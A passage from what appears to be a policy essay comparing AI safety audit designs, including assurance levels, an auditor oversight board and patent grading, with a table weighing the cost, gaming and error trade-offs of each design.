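| 2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | The company's tests give the reported result when she repeats a sample, and the model on sale is the one she examined | Problems in areas she didn't sample; hidden models; sophisticated fraud | Early to mid-2026 |
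| 3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | The company has no large undisclosed training runs, and its release decisions follow its rules | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring | Possibly early 2027 |
| 4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | The company is keeping its commitments even if it is trying hard to cheat | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of | Possibly late 2027 |

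Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 as the minimum for frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. Level 2 is the lowest level at which an auditor would probably notice if staff had reported an early version's results as those of the final model. METR's recent work at Anthropic has some features of level 2, including access to extensive private data, but its reviews have covered particular risks at one company, and level 2 audits of every large developer are still some way off.

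The Illinois audit doesn't fit neatly into any level of the scale. The auditor sees unredacted documents, which goes beyond level 1, but may never get to test the model, which level 1 includes. The audit also couldn't reach level 3 under its current payment rule, because level 3 requires someone other than the audited company to pay.

A high audit level indicates only that the auditor is probably right. If a developer set its danger threshold at a reckless 60%, a level 4 audit could still establish almost beyond doubt that it had kept its promise. Brundage and colleagues treat the choice of standard as a separate question, so a label would need to show both the level and the standard.

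They also want a body to oversee AI auditors, modeled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, a nonprofit that the US created after accounting scandals at Enron and elsewhere to supervise the auditors of listed companies. It would set standards, accredit audit firms, inspect their work, and withdraw accreditation or impose fines. Governments would approve its standards, and much of its board would come from outside the AI and auditing industries.

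This body could also measure errors by paying a second auditor to repeat an audit with the same access. Patent researchers have learned a lot by comparing different offices' decisions on the same invention, and no such evidence exists for AI audits. Repeat audits would take up scarce experts' time, but even two or three a year would show whether competent auditors reach the same conclusions.

### Grading patents instead of passing them

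Baharad and Parchomovsky, two legal scholars, think patent examination wastes information by ending in a yes or no. They propose that US examiners give each accepted invention a grade from 1 to 5. A grade 1 patent would last four years, and each further grade would add four more, up to the usual 20. Owners of patents below grade 3 would not get preliminary injunctions, which are court orders that stop a rival's sales before trial. Grades would also show competitors which patents are worth challenging.

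Patent grades rate the invention, whereas Assurance Levels rate the examination. A grade 5 patent covers a strong invention, but a level 4 audit could give great confidence that a company's safeguards are terrible. An AI regulator could publish both kinds of rating and reward good findings, for example by allowing more time before the next full audit.

Baharad and Parchomovsky expect grading to add almost no work for examiners, who already know how inventive an application is by the time they finish. That seems optimistic, because the five largest patent offices disagreed on 31% of inventions when choosing between only two answers, and applicants would fight hard over the line between grades 2 and 3. AI developers would also fight over their grades, and an auditor who depended on them for work would be tempted to grade generously.

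The two scholars suggest testing the grades against court results, since judges should strike down more grade 1 patents than grade 5 ones. This test could mislead, because companies would consider the grade when deciding whether to settle, and the cases that reached a judge might again be close calls. There are no court results for AI safety reports, so an overseer would have to rely on repeated audits to find out whether the grades meant anything.

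### The designs compared

In the table, E marks cells based on evidence from patents, trademarks or published AI documents, and A marks cells based on argument or a rough estimate. Even with the E cells, lawmakers are making an inference when they apply the patent and trademark results to AI.

| Design | Cost | Gaming | Errors | Later disputes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept as filed | Very low for the office (E) | Heavy when an unchecked certificate is valuable (E) | Lets bad filings through (E) | Left to challengers, many of whom can't afford them (E) |
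| Examine everything | About $1 million or more per developer at level 2 (A) | Filers choose favorable evidence (E) | Fewer bad filings pass; some good ones fail (E) | Continue, since examiners miss things (E) |
| Random audit | Low per filing (E) | False proof; vaguer claims (E for trademarks, A for AI) | Finds widespread overclaiming but can miss a single lie (E, A) | Removes some bad filings before anyone sues (A) |
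| Examination before reliance | Low, because few filers ask (E) | Owners bluff with unexamined rights (E) | Bad filings remain until someone uses them (E) | Blocks lawsuits over unexamined rights (E) |
| Closer review of riskier models | Moderate (A) | Lazy testing to stay below the trigger (A) | Depend on the trigger (A) | Fewer over the filings that matter most (A) |
| Outside objections | Falls largely on objectors (E) | Repeated challenges to wear down a filer (A) | Finds faults that examiners missed (E) | Earlier and cheaper than court (E) |
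| Penalties for false statements | Low until a case goes to court (A) | Vague wording (A) | Little effect unless someone checks (E) | More arguments about good faith (A) |
| Label | Very low (A) | Narrow checks advertised as broad ones (A) | No fewer, but they mislead fewer readers (A) | Shows challengers what nobody has checked (A) |
| List of changes | Very low (A) | Omitted changes (E); wholesale rewriting (A) | Exposes weakened promises but not false results (A) | Gives challengers a record of earlier promises (A) |
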